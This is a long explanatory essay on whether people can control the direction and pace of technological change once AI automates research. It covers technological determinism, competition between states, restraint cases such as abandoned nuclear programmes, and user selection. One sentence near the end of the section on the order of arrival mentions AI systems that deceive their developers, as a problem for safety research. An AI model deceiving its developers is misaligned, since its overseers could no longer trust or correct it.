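# Human control over the direction and pace of technological change after transformative AI

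## What control of technological change means

Human control over technological change is people's ability to decide which technologies come into use, how soon, and for what purposes. Philosophers and historians of technology have long disputed how much of this ability people have ever had. The dispute now matters in practice because AI systems do a growing share of research, including research on improving AI. If machines come to do most of the inventing, the speed at which people think, learn and train their successors will no longer limit how fast new technologies appear.

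### Technological change, its direction and its pace

Economists usually divide technological change into three stages, following Joseph Schumpeter. *Environmental Policy and Technological Change* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2002) defines invention as the first development of a new product or process, innovation as bringing it to market, and diffusion as its gradual adoption by firms and individuals. Most inventions never reach the market. A firm can also innovate without inventing anything, by bringing to market an idea that others left unused. The OECD's *Oslo Manual 2018*, an international guide to measuring innovation, adds that experience in use feeds back into design, so the process is not linear, and that organisations sometimes abandon an innovation after reviewing it. People can therefore intervene at many points, from research funding to the sale of products.

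Diffusion is slow even when the new technology is plainly better. The mechanical reaper, hybrid corn and industrial robots all spread gradually. In one standard model a technology spreads like a disease, by contact between those who have adopted it and those who have not. If f is the share of potential users who have adopted and c is a measure of contagiousness, then

df/dt = c f (1 − f).

Adoption is slow at first, fastest when half the potential users have switched, and slow again near the end, which gives an S-shaped curve. Nobody has to plan this curve, but a government can change it because it depends partly on what the technology costs.

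The direction of technological change is which technologies people develop and adopt, in what form and in what order. Its pace is how much technological change occurs in a given calendar time. Jaffe and colleagues give a formal version of the distinction. They write the growth of an economy's output as

y = A + β<sub>L</sub>l + β<sub>K</sub>k + β<sub>E</sub>e,

where y, l, k and e are the percentage growth rates of output, labour, capital and environmental inputs, such as the capacity of air and water to absorb waste. Each β is the responsiveness of output to one input. A is the growth that would occur if no input grew at all, so a larger A means faster progress. A shift in the βs means that progress favours some inputs over others. Two countries could have the same A while one develops machines that save labour and the other machines that save fuel. The equation is a crude guide to direction,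 though, because it counts outputs at their market prices, and a vaccine and a weapon of equal price look the same in it.

How much innovation there is and whether its direction is good are separate questions. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) combines a simple model with rough estimates from several studies and finds that markets may substantially distort the direction of technology in industrial automation, health care and energy. The evidence is only suggestive, but it is enough to show why the amount of innovation and the quality of its direction need different measures.

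### Transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, in part by automating research. The comparison comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Under Karnofsky's broader definition, AI could also qualify without doing any research, by doing the work that accounts for most of the world's full-time jobs, or through surveillance or autonomous weapons. Automated research matters most for the direction and pace of technology. AI systems could do everything human scientists would need to do, without human help, to develop a technology that then drives the transition.

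The threshold is vague, as Karnofsky conceded. By 2019 consultants were already calling AI transformative because it was changing how businesses work, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objected that such effects fall far short of an industrial revolution. Automation of research is easier to observe. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite figures from the AI company Anthropic, according to which AI systems carried out 1% of its research and development on their own in March 2026, with only broad human supervision, and 26% by August.

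### A test of control

*The contours of control* (Shepherd 2013) describes control as the ability to bring about what one intends repeatedly and across varied circumstances. In one of its examples, a hopeless baseball player called Frankie shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings wildly and hits one. His intention caused the swing and the result matched the intention, but he did not control it, because he could not do it again if the ball came in an inch higher or a little faster. Control also comes in degrees. A darts player who aims at the bullseye 100 times might hit it 11 times, land within one inch 46 times and within five inches 82 times. That player has little control over hitting the bullseye but a good deal over landing within five inches of it. *Control*, a philosophy poster from Florida State University, expresses the same idea in terms of probability, saying that an agent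 controls a state of affairs to the degree that the agent's wishes, in causing it, also make it likely.

For technological change, the idea yields a working test in three parts. People control an outcome to the extent that

- the outcome depends on what they choose,
- it tends to match what they intended, and
- they can revise the choice later.

Shepherd's account supports the conditions of dependence and match. Revision is added here because a technology spreads over decades and, as the OECD notes, people can fully assess an innovation's value only some time after they introduce it. First intentions are often mistaken over such a long period, and making results match intentions is mostly a matter of correcting those intentions. A darts player can control a throw without being able to call the dart back, but the throw is over in a second and its aim is clear. A single irreversible decision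 can also be under control when someone takes it, though its consequences may not be.

Forecasting a technological change and adapting to it are useful, but neither is control, because control requires influence over what happens. A harbour master can know the time of high tide years ahead and move the boats accordingly, but the tide comes in whatever anyone chooses. Similarly, correctly foreseeing a new kind of machine and preparing for it does not in itself give a company any influence over whether the machine arrives.

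A footpath across a field is a harder case. Each walker takes the shortest way to the other side, the grass wears thin, later walkers follow the bare strip, and after a year there is a path. The path depends entirely on human choices, and each walker fully controlled their own route, but nobody intended the path and no walker can move it alone. The economics site Econlib calls such a pattern "an unintended order of intentional action". The path can still come under control later if the owner of the field puts up a fence or lays paving somewhere else, so a process that nobody controls now may still be controllable. The walkers lack someone who can act on the whole path, or a way to act on it together.

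In a planned vaccination campaign, by comparison, health officials choose whom to vaccinate and in what order, aim for a certain level of coverage, and count doses to see whether they are reaching it. If a district falls behind, they can send more staff, and if a side effect appears, they can stop. The campaign passes all three parts of the test, though never completely, because some people refuse, supplies run short, the virus changes, and nobody can take back a dose already given.

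Much technological change falls somewhere between unplanned change and a coordinated effort. Firms and buyers make deliberate choices at every stage, but those choices often add up to a result that none of them intended.

### Four grades of control

People can have control over a technology at four grades, and having one does not guarantee the others.

Refusal means keeping a technology out of use altogether. It requires everyone who could build the technology to abstain. If one capable developer goes ahead, the others' refusal only delays its use.

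Changing the timing of a technology means accepting that it will come but moving the date. The date matters because people need time to adjust and because it affects the order in which technologies arrive. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) treats it as a key question whether defensive applications are in place before harmful uses spread. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI models with advanced biological skills arriving before adequate safeguards against misuse. Pace and direction overlap, since holding back one technology relative to another changes their order, which is part of direction.

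Choosing among variants means accepting a general technology and deciding what form it takes, such as which engine, fuel or safety features to use. Prices and rules are the usual means. Jaffe and colleagues expect firms to look for cleaner methods when environmental policy makes pollution more expensive, although they note that analysts disagree about how strongly the evidence supports this.

Setting the ends means deciding what the technology is for. The OECD discusses transport without carbon emissions. A government that adopts this end needs carmakers, drivers and electricity suppliers to change together, and some necessary participants, such as operators of a dense charging network, may not exist yet. This is the most demanding grade of control, because every part of the system has to serve the chosen purpose. It is also the easiest to lack without noticing. A small country that imports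 all its machinery can ban a product, postpone it or pick the best available model, and still have almost no say in what the machinery was designed to do.

### The biological clocks

Technological change is biologically paced when human bodies limit its speed, and they do so through four clocks.

The slowest timescale is the genetic generation. *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years* (2023) estimates from patterns of mutation in whole genomes that the average gap between parents and children over that period was 26.9 years, so fewer than four generations fit into a century. Technology has long changed faster than this because people can pass on tools and knowledge without waiting for genes to change, but the length of a generation still limits how fast ordinary inheritance can alter people themselves.

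Training a researcher takes two decades or more, and computers and the internet have not shortened it. In 2024 the median age of people receiving a research doctorate in the United States was 31.4, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a government agency. The agency's *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate* puts the time from bachelor's degree to doctorate at 8.6 years, the same as in 1974, after a peak of 10.8 years in 1994. Some of that time is spent in jobs rather than study, but the time from the start of graduate school to the doctorate was also the same in 1974 and 2024, at 7.3 years.

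Control also depends on the speed of human thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that making technology advance ten times faster is like making everything that doesn't speed up with it ten times slower. They ask the reader to imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 with all its inventions, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

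Finally, the number of people available also sets the pace of technological change. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that world research effort grows by less than 5% a year, so it takes at least 14 years to double. Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold.

AI can remove the last three clocks from research work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists the relevant advantages of digital systems over brains. More computing power speeds up their internal processing. Engineers can copy a system without loss, including everything it has learned, so training happens once per system rather than once per researcher. Many copies can also share what each of them learns. The supply of researchers then depends on chips and electricity. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level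 at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. The genetic clock still applies to people but not to AI systems.

Some limits on the pace of research remain. Large training runs can take three months or more. Experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval also take time, and drug trials have to wait for patients' bodies to respond. Chan and colleagues allow that, for such reasons, even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress very much. Experts disagree about how much AI would speed up AI research itself. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasters estimated the chance that six years of AI progress would soon be compressed into two. Their estimates rose to 18%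 in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

However much AI speeds up technological change, the people who have to make choices about it still read, argue, vote and hold hearings at human speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the Cuban missile crisis, run ten times faster, would have lasted 31 hours, and they quote Robert F. Kennedy's judgment that having to decide within 24 hours would have led to a far riskier course. Institutions add further delays. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US drug regulator held a key meeting on emergency use of a vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

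Faster change mainly makes the third part of the test harder to meet. A regulator with a tenth of the time to notice and reverse a mistake has less control, even if its legal powers are the same. AI advisers could speed up analysis, and Chan and colleagues count faster steering among the possible benefits of AI. If people went further and left the decisions to AI systems, the results would match human intentions only to the extent that the systems carried them out.

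### Three separate questions

Debates about technology often confuse three questions that need separate answers: whether anyone can control its development, who controls it, and whether their control would be good.

Whether people can control technological change at all depends on what causes it, which the three-part test is meant to assess. If technology develops regardless of what people choose, it makes no difference who is in charge. But if it develops through many people's separate choices, without anyone coordinating them, control is missing but might be created.

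Who has control depends on whose intentions the outcome matches. "People" may mean the users of a product, the owners of a company, a government or humanity as a whole, and steering technology is much harder for a whole civilisation than for a firm. Faster progress could widen the gap between these groups. Chan and colleagues warn that existing checks on power work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others, and that a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. Technology would then be under human control in the sense that a few leaders controlled it, but everybody else would be unable to influence it.

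Whether control would be good is a question of value, and some people who think control is possible still oppose it. Effective accelerationists, a movement with a following in Silicon Valley, favour fast and unconstrained development guided by markets. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes their position and criticises it, above all for its blind faith in markets. An older and more careful argument on the same side comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that order in society needs no designer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* gives the example of natural languages, which evolve by a process nobody had to invent. Languages work well without anyone in control of them, so the absence of control is not in itself a harm. Undirected technology may not turn out as well, and Acemoglu's estimates for automation, health care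 and energy are some evidence that it often does not.

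## Whether the direction of technology can be chosen

Technological determinism is a family of views on which technology develops by its own logic, shapes society, or both, largely regardless of what people choose. Scholars mostly use the phrase to criticise one another. Allan Dafoe, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject and now directs frontier safety and governance at the AI company Google DeepMind, recalled in a February 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a department at Cornell had dismissed determinism as a straw man. Dafoe's 2015 typology separates several claims that people confuse under the name and that have quite different implications for control.

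### Several claims under one name

The boldest claim is that technology is autonomous. The French social thinker Jacques Ellul wrote of *la technique*, roughly the rule of whatever works best. In his view, people are under so much pressure to choose the effective method that the choice is hardly theirs. The political theorist Langdon Winner also wrote about autonomous technology. If technology is autonomous, outcomes do not depend on what people choose, and control fails the first part of the test.

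Technological momentum is the claim that a system becomes hard to leave once people have built and paid for it. American cities spread out around the car, and giving them dense, walkable centres is now difficult. The original choice may have been quite free, but revising it is expensive. Winner also described societies as adrift on a "sea of unintended consequences", where choices matter a great deal but results seldom match intentions.

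Technological politics, the view that people build their aims into technology, is nearly the opposite of technological autonomy. The planners of Paris laid out straight boulevards partly so that cavalry could reach riots quickly. In New York, the planner Robert Moses allegedly built bridges too low for buses to keep people without cars, many of them Black, away from the beach. If such stories are true, somebody controls how technology shapes society, but the people who live with the technology do not.

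A later generation of historians and sociologists, the social constructivists, reacted against Ellul and Winner by studying in detail how particular technologies came about. They found rival visions, dead ends and detours, and no evidence that the bicycle had to look the way it does. Dafoe accepts these findings but limits their scope. Scholars who study events up close tend to credit individuals and ideas for the outcome, while those who study centuries tend to credit larger forces. Dafoe compares them to scientists who explain waves by wind or thrown stones and dismiss a colleague who has noticed that high water follows the Moon, though all of them are right at different scales.

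Limiting determinism to broad trends over centuries makes it easier to defend but less informative. Over centuries, societies have come to use more energy, put up taller buildings and travel faster. A prediction of such trends can be correct and still leave open most of what people argue about, such as whether to build cities for cars.

### How competition narrows choice

In Dafoe's explanation of the large-scale patterns, military–economic adaptationism, every society is at first free to use, ignore or ban a new technology. One society uses it in a way that makes it richer or stronger, and its neighbours then face a stronger competitor in trade or war. They can adopt the technology too, or do without it and gradually lose resources to the society that adopted it. After enough of this competition, the surviving societies all use the technology, including some that would have preferred not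 to.

Such selection happens at several levels. Psychology and culture determine what a few people do locally, but anyone who wants a way of life to spread needs resources, and so faces economic and then military competition. Dafoe places the natural environment above these, because a society can beat all its rivals and still exhaust its land. Much of the pressure works through anticipation. Governments often reform before they lose a war, just as aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of crashing one plane after another. This is one reason competition is hard to see in any single decision. It also makes the theory hard to refute, because a reform made for quite different reasons can always be interpreted as a response to a distant threat.

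Dafoe's main case is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for over two centuries, brought the country's gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon and demanded trade. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Protected by the sea, Japan had refused Western technology for some seven or eight generations, but it no longer could. In this case, competition limited how long the country could choose, and that depended on how soon a stronger rival could reach it.

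Military competition less obviously constrains a rich and secure country. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and hardly chooses its housing policy for fear of invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a good deal, but noted that appeals to national security still influence governments. If the pressure can decline, how far it constrains choice is an empirical question.

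### Two centuries of technology adoption

Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, measured it for the speed of adoption. They tracked twenty technologies, among them railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. Their measure of competition is how evenly power is spread among states. If state *i* holds a share π<sub>i</sub> of the world's power resources (population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel, and energy use) and there are *n* states, the concentration of power is

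S = √[(Σπ<sub>i</sub>² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)].

S is 0 when all states are equally strong and 1 when one state holds everything. A low value means more rivals of similar strength and, on their theory, more reason to worry about falling behind.

They derive this from a model in which a government chooses how much to support a new technology, on a scale *s* from 0 to 1. Established firms lobby against the technology and consumers lobby for it. The government ends up choosing the *s* that maximises

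3V(s; τ) + g<sub>f</sub>(s) + g<sub>c</sub>(s),

where g<sub>f</sub> and g<sub>c</sub> are what firms and consumers gain or lose directly from the technology. V is the expected result of disputes with other states, and it counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers all suffer if the country loses. When the international system becomes more competitive (a higher τ), extra technology buys more security, so even firms that dislike it have less reason to resist.

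Milner and Solstad's data fit the model. They estimate that use of the technologies per person grew about 31% faster when concentration was one standard deviation below its average (5.6% a year instead of 4.26%). This effect was larger than that of war, civil war or a similar change in how democratic a country was. Changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption, which makes it less likely that adoption was driving concentration.

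The estimate is less precise than it looks. The main regression has 82,567 observations, but concentration has only one value for the whole world each year, so the evidence about it comes from fewer than 200 years of a single history, and adjacent years are similar. Something else that changed slowly, such as recovery from the world wars, could have affected both variables. The study is also about pace more than direction. It covers twenty technologies that many countries eventually used, so it cannot show whether competition forced societies to adopt technologies they would otherwise have refused permanently. It does support a weaker form of Dafoe's mechanism, in which competitive pressure rises and falls. Governments gave way more easily to domestic opponents of new technology when power was concentrated.

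### The argument that the future is already fixed

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) defends a much stronger determinism. It argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and in roughly the same way, whatever people choose now. It compares humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

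1. Every invention depends on earlier ones, and once those are in place somebody soon makes it, often several people independently.
2. Societies with no contact arrive at the same basic technologies, because there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.
3. People can give up a technology that has good substitutes, but not one that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.
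4. AI that replaces workers completely offers such advantages, and AI that only assists them cannot compete with it.

They conclude that full automation of work is inevitable and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or leave it to others. They separately claim that automation would be good, mainly because of the medical cures and material wealth it would bring.

The essay's three authors have a commercial interest in its conclusion. They work at Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate the whole economy, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. People may feel easier about working on automation if they think it will come anyway. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago answers the essay point by point and compares its outlook to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before birth who will be saved. Drago has an opposing interest as a co-founder of Workshop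 Labs, which builds AI models aligned to individual users. Both sides' arguments still have to be judged on their merits.

Drago also cites the recruiting as evidence against inevitability, since nobody would need persuading to build automation if it were inevitable. This objection is weak because Barnett and colleagues say openly that people can hasten or delay automation. Of the four grades of control, they accept that people can change the timing but deny that people can refuse automation, choose among variants or set the ends.

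### Repeated invention

The evidence for the first premise is good but limited. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. More recently, OpenAI trained the language model GPT-4 in 2022, and Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to do so first existed around 2020.

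These cases show that particular inventors are replaceable. Hall and Héroult worked in industrial economies where there was demand for cheap aluminium, and they could draw on the same chemistry. Their coinciding inventions are weak evidence of what would have happened if people had wanted something else.

The dependence of some inventions on earlier ones also does not settle the order of all inventions. Lenses have to come before telescopes, but they need not come before electric light. Drago's example is that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. Two independent chains of three inventions, each with a fixed order inside it, can be combined in 20 different orders, and two chains of ten can be combined in 184,756. Economic incentives make some of these orders far more likely than others, but governments and funders can change incentives.

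The history of AI supports both sides. Dafoe thinks that neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI, had to wait until computing was cheap, and that any doctoral student could then have stumbled on the key ideas, so the breakthrough had a natural window. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, suggests that early hardware and funding favoured a rival approach based on symbols and rules, and may have held neural networks back by decades. Both could be right, because a window can last decades, which gives the people alive at the time a lot of room to choose.

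### Isolated societies and the wheel

As evidence of convergence, Barnett and colleagues compare the Aztecs and the Spanish, who met in 1519 after more than 10,000 years of separate development. Both had irrigated agriculture, cities laid out on a grid, monumental stone buildings, currency, tax officials and standing armies. They also list the wheel among inventions that distant civilisations made independently.

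The wheel is an awkward example for determinists. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, even though the Maya built paved roads, one of them over sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas of South America had llamas but used them to carry goods on their backs. A determinist might answer that a handcart or a llama cart was not worth the trouble on the terrain these people had to cross. That could well be true, but it would mean that the best technology depends on local circumstances, which weakens the general law of convergence to the claim that people in similar situations often do similar things.

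The wheel reached the Aztecs with the Spanish conquest, as Dafoe's mechanism would predict. His kind of determinism allows isolated societies to differ for thousands of years if no stronger neighbour arrives, while Barnett and colleagues' determinism requires them to develop the same technologies without any contact.

Maas has collected many cases in which premodern societies took different paths. Cahokia, in North America, became a complex and dominant hierarchical society without writing. In *No True Scotland*, Maas argues that dismissing such cases as not real technological civilisations becomes circular if a civilisation counts as real only when it has writing, roads and stone monuments, because all real civilisations will then have converged on these by definition. The surviving record is also biased towards technology that lasts. The Kushan empire built wooden towers of perhaps 400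 to 700 feet near modern Peshawar, which burned down completely after lightning strikes, and plenty of other unusual technology must have left as little behind.

The best reason for discounting premodern cases comes from the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, whom Maas quotes. Heilbroner thought that technology followed a more haphazard path before capitalism because no "economic force field" guided how people used inventions. Maas replies that historians still disagree about which earlier technologies the industrial revolution needed, so nobody can say which earlier lines of development could not have led to industry. This reply shows that other routes to industry may have existed, but not that a society could stay on a different route today, when its competitors are a few hours away by plane.

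### Technologies that people gave up

The third premise matters most because it rules out refusal. Barnett and colleagues expect critics to mention nuclear power, which the United States nearly stopped building. They answer that coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. They also cite the American government's failure to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. Its controls collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

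Nuclear weapons are a less clear case than this suggests. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Maas reports that states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. Some of those states could rely on an ally's weapons instead. Even so, although humanity failed to prevent the development of nuclear weapons, it has had considerable success in limiting who has them, and no state has used one in war since 1945. One reason, according to Milner and Solstad, is that the United States and the Soviet Union held so much of the world's power during the Cold War that they could cooperate to stop the technology from spreading.

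Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning seems to be an exception. They reply that cloning would take many decades to bring a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation, so its absence is weak evidence. This is a fair point, because a clone of a great scientist would still need a childhood and an education. A country that bans cloning therefore loses nothing for decades, while banning a better computer program may put it at a disadvantage within a year. But their reply also implies that a technology can be delayed for a generation, which is valuable if people use the time to prepare.

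Maas's list of cases of restraint is much longer. Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radioactive dust as a weapon, and the Soviet Union cancelled an early version of the internet. Nobody in England pursued mechanised sawmills for centuries, because people wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Maas has counted about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need proper analysis. The true number may be higher, because unbuilt projects leave few records and later observers tend to assume they would never have worked.

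However, a long list of cases does not show how often restraint happens, because nobody knows how many tempting technologies there were in total. The cases also mix moral refusal with high costs, bureaucratic infighting and mistakes. Even the causes are disputable. Maas attributes the decline of the early electric car partly to a feeling that petrol engines were more masculine, but poor batteries are at least as plausible an explanation. In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas argues that restraint came more easily where a project had a long and uncertain path with nothing to sell along the way, where one institution owned it, or where the public disliked it, and that these conditions are weak or absent for AI.

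Drago objects that the third premise is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always say that a technology people gave up was not really decisive. The premise becomes testable if we judge the advantage by what decision-makers believed before they decided. By that standard, the abandoned nuclear programmes are the best evidence for restraint, since decision-makers in 1960 did not think atomic bombs were useless. These cases suggest that individual states can refuse even a very powerful technology, but they don't show that all capable states can do so at once, which worldwide refusal would require.

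The comparison to a stream in a valley also leaves out that people, unlike water, sometimes learn to cooperate. States and firms currently coordinate poorly, and the essay treats this as permanent. If they became better at making and enforcing agreements, they might together give up a technology that none of them could give up alone without falling behind. Whether they will become better at it is uncertain, but Barnett and colleagues do not try to show that they won't, as their argument requires.

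### Assisting workers or replacing them

Barnett and colleagues expect technology that replaces workers to beat technology that assists them. Their example is cleaning, where a better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in each room but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Drago accepts that competition is fierce but thinks assistive technology could keep up, through personal models that hold their users' knowledge or powerful systems restricted to narrow fields such as biology. Drago also argues that people about to lose their jobs would be eager customers, and that having many customers would make the technology improve rapidly.

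The hope of rapid improvement rests on learning curves, and solar power is Drago's main example. In the usual model, a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time its total output doubles. At 20% per doubling, ten doublings cut the cost by almost 90%. A technology that is too expensive to sell can therefore become cheap if somebody pays for the early doublings. Governments did this for renewable energy, which now competes with fossil fuels on cost.

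Solar power is good evidence that public choices can change which variant of a technology wins, and it counts against the claim that technologies arrive in the same order whatever people do. But it does not weaken the third premise, because nobody had to give up energy, and Barnett and colleagues already allow for choice among substitutes. Dafoe doubts that early investment often changes the long-run path, since some technologies are much more viable than others. The argument then depends on whether assistance is a close substitute for automation. Drago's case relied partly on the clumsiness of AI agents in 2025, and that part is weaker now that AI systems do a growing share of Anthropic's research largely on their own.

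### Control over the order of arrival

Even if people cannot choose the endpoint of technological change, they may be able to choose the order in which technologies arrive. Differential technological development is the strategy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe gives the example of the seatbelt, which does not depend on the petrol engine, so somebody could have invented it before the car and drivers would not have waited decades for it. A vaccine developed before an outbreak also fits this strategy, as does a clean energy source that becomes cheap before a dirty one spreads.

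A simple calculation shows why order matters when the endpoint does not change. Suppose that a dangerous technology and its remedy will both certainly exist by 2100, and that in each year with the danger but without the remedy there is a probability *p* of catastrophe. If the gap lasts *g* years, the chance of catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>g</sup>.

With *p* at 2%, a gap of 20 years gives a chance of about 33%, and a gap of 10 years about 18%. The same inventions exist by 2100 in both cases, but people are more likely to survive to use them if the gap is shorter. Because a fixed set of technologies is compatible with very different futures, control over their order would still be possible even if much of what Barnett and colleagues say is true. Only their claim that the order is also fixed would rule it out, and that claim has the least evidence.

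Even when people can change the direction of technology, doing so deliberately is hard. Dafoe notes that someone has to see two workable paths before others have taken one, and that reliably spotting even one is hard enough that anyone who could do it could get rich. They then have to predict where each path leads, and people have a poor record of predicting even the direct effects of inventions. The market may also produce the same technology without their efforts. Researchers worried about AI safety helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains AI systems on people's judgments of their answers. Companies turned out to need it to make their products usable, and Dafoe guesses that without the safety researchers it might have arrived roughly two years later. Dafoe still considers safety research a very good bet, and recommends working on problems that the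 market will not solve in time, such as AI systems that deceive their developers.

### What automated research would change

Automated research would strengthen the first premise. When copies of a capable system can try every promising idea at once, less time will pass between an invention becoming possible and somebody making it. Individual inventors would be even more replaceable than Hall and Héroult were. Automation would also remove one of Drago's reasons for optimism. Drago argues that a few talented people can redirect AI because companies depend on them so heavily that Meta reportedly offered one researcher more than a billion dollars. A company that has automated its research can ignore a researcher who refuses to take part.

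The effect on order is less clear. If the scarce input is computing power, whoever owns it can decide what millions of artificial researchers work on, and could switch them from weapons to vaccines with an instruction instead of twenty years of training. Protective inventions that nobody could afford to develop would become cheap to develop. AI advisers might also help with the predictions that Dafoe finds difficult. These changes would give the owners of the computers more control over direction, but the protective inventions would be developed only if those owners wanted them.

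Competition would also work faster. Japan had two centuries before Perry's ships arrived, but a country that refuses automated research might have only a few years before its rivals are far ahead. Cloning is an exception because its advantages have to wait for a child to grow up, and few advantages would be delayed that long. In this respect the third premise becomes stronger, unless one state or company gains such a large lead that it no longer has serious rivals. Dafoe's mechanism depends on rivalry, so the pressure to adopt the most effective technology would then fall, and the direction of technology would depend on what the winner wanted.

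## Whether users direct the evolution of technology

Competing firms need customers, so people may be able to control technology without treaties or governments. If nobody buys a machine, its maker eventually stops producing it and other firms have no reason to copy it. Through this process, called user selection, people's choices to adopt, use or reject a technology determine which versions survive and which ones makers copy. On an optimistic view, billions of these small decisions already give the public control over the direction of technological change.

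### Evolution with people in it

Theories of technological evolution explain change as repeated variation, selection and retention. People make variants of a technology, buyers and users select some of them, and makers retain the successful features in what they build next. The historian George Basalla applied this scheme to artefacts in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988). Brey (2008) explains in *Technological Design as an Evolutionary Process* that Basalla treats a type of artefact as a species and individual objects as its members. Hammers vary, new hammers resemble old ones, and some kinds of hammer do better than others. They do better because of economic, military, social and cultural pressures on the people who choose hammers, so Basalla thinks technological evolution resembles the breeding of plants and animals more than natural selection. Unlike separate species, which usually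 cannot interbreed, unrelated types of artefact combine easily, as the telephone and the camera did.

In *Innovation and Selection in Evolutionary Models of Technology*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (1997) objects that artefacts are the wrong unit, since a technique as useful as washing one's hands before eating involves hardly any. He instead follows the evolution of techniques, which are sets of instructions for producing something. The techniques a society could use rest on a much larger body of useful knowledge, though the knowledge behind a particular technique can be very limited. Europeans took cinchona bark, which contains quinine, against malaria from the late seventeenth century without knowing why it worked. Selection happens when a firm or household consciously chooses one technique from many. A rejected technique may be recoverable, because knowledge can outlast use. In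 the twentieth century, Joseph Needham and his associates reconstructed a Chinese clock of 1086 from the original pictures and some assumptions, although the ability to build it had disappeared centuries earlier.

Biologists usually describe evolution as blind because neither mutation nor natural selection is directed toward a goal. Neither Basalla nor Mokyr thinks technological change is blind in this sense. Brey argues that it can still count as evolution because foresight also has a place in nature, as when predators choose prey and animals choose mates. Breeders go further and try to produce offspring with particular traits, but a breeder who wants white rabbits with black heads does not fully control how the litter turns out.

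According to Brey, foresight matters much more when designers create variants of a technology than when those variants undergo selection. Designers have much less influence over selection, which also depends on sellers, users, regulators and chance events. They can write manuals, offer training or try to restrict where people use a product, but many have found that they cannot predict what will sell. Brey concludes that no party can control the process, but the argument supports only the weaker claim that nobody controls it completely. A group with partial influence over selection, most obviously users, could still make some outcomes much more likely than others.

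Critics doubt that the comparison with biology holds at all. *The structure of invention* (2007) objects that radar did not come from random variation of radio circuits. The philosopher Tim Lewens objects that nobody has a robust account of how artefacts reproduce, and MacIntyre (2015) tries to answer him in a dissertation on technological determinism. These are serious problems for a strictly Darwinian theory, but the case for user control needs only that variants differ, that people adopt some and not others, and that makers copy what succeeds.

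The anthropologist Robert Aunger, whom Brey also discusses, has a more radical theory that would undermine user control. He treats ideas themselves as products of blind variation and selection, and designers and users as merely their hosts. But a preference can affect what happens even if nobody chose its causes. For example, a man who likes sweet tea because his parents did still controls how much sugar goes into his cup.

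### The argument from adoption

The user-direction argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. A version of a technology survives only if people adopt it.
2. Users decide which versions to adopt.
3. Therefore users decide the direction of technological change.

The best-known historical support for the view that users direct the evolution of technology is Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's 1984 study of the bicycle. In the 1870s the leading design was the high-wheeler, or penny-farthing, whose rider sat above an enormous front wheel. Athletic young men admired it because it was fast and took nerve to ride, while women in long skirts and many older men considered it dangerous. Pinch and Bijker treated these as separate social groups with separate problems, and traced the designs that makers tried in response, including smaller front wheels, saddles set further back and a chain drive to the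 rear wheel.

John Boyd Dunlop introduced the air-filled bicycle tyre in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists, who were not bothered by vibration, laughed at it until riders using it began to win races. They then came to see it as a way to go faster. By Pinch and Bijker's count, the modern bicycle design took nineteen years to settle, from 1879 to 1898. Engineering alone did not determine which bicycles were good during that time, because people disagreed about what a bicycle was for.

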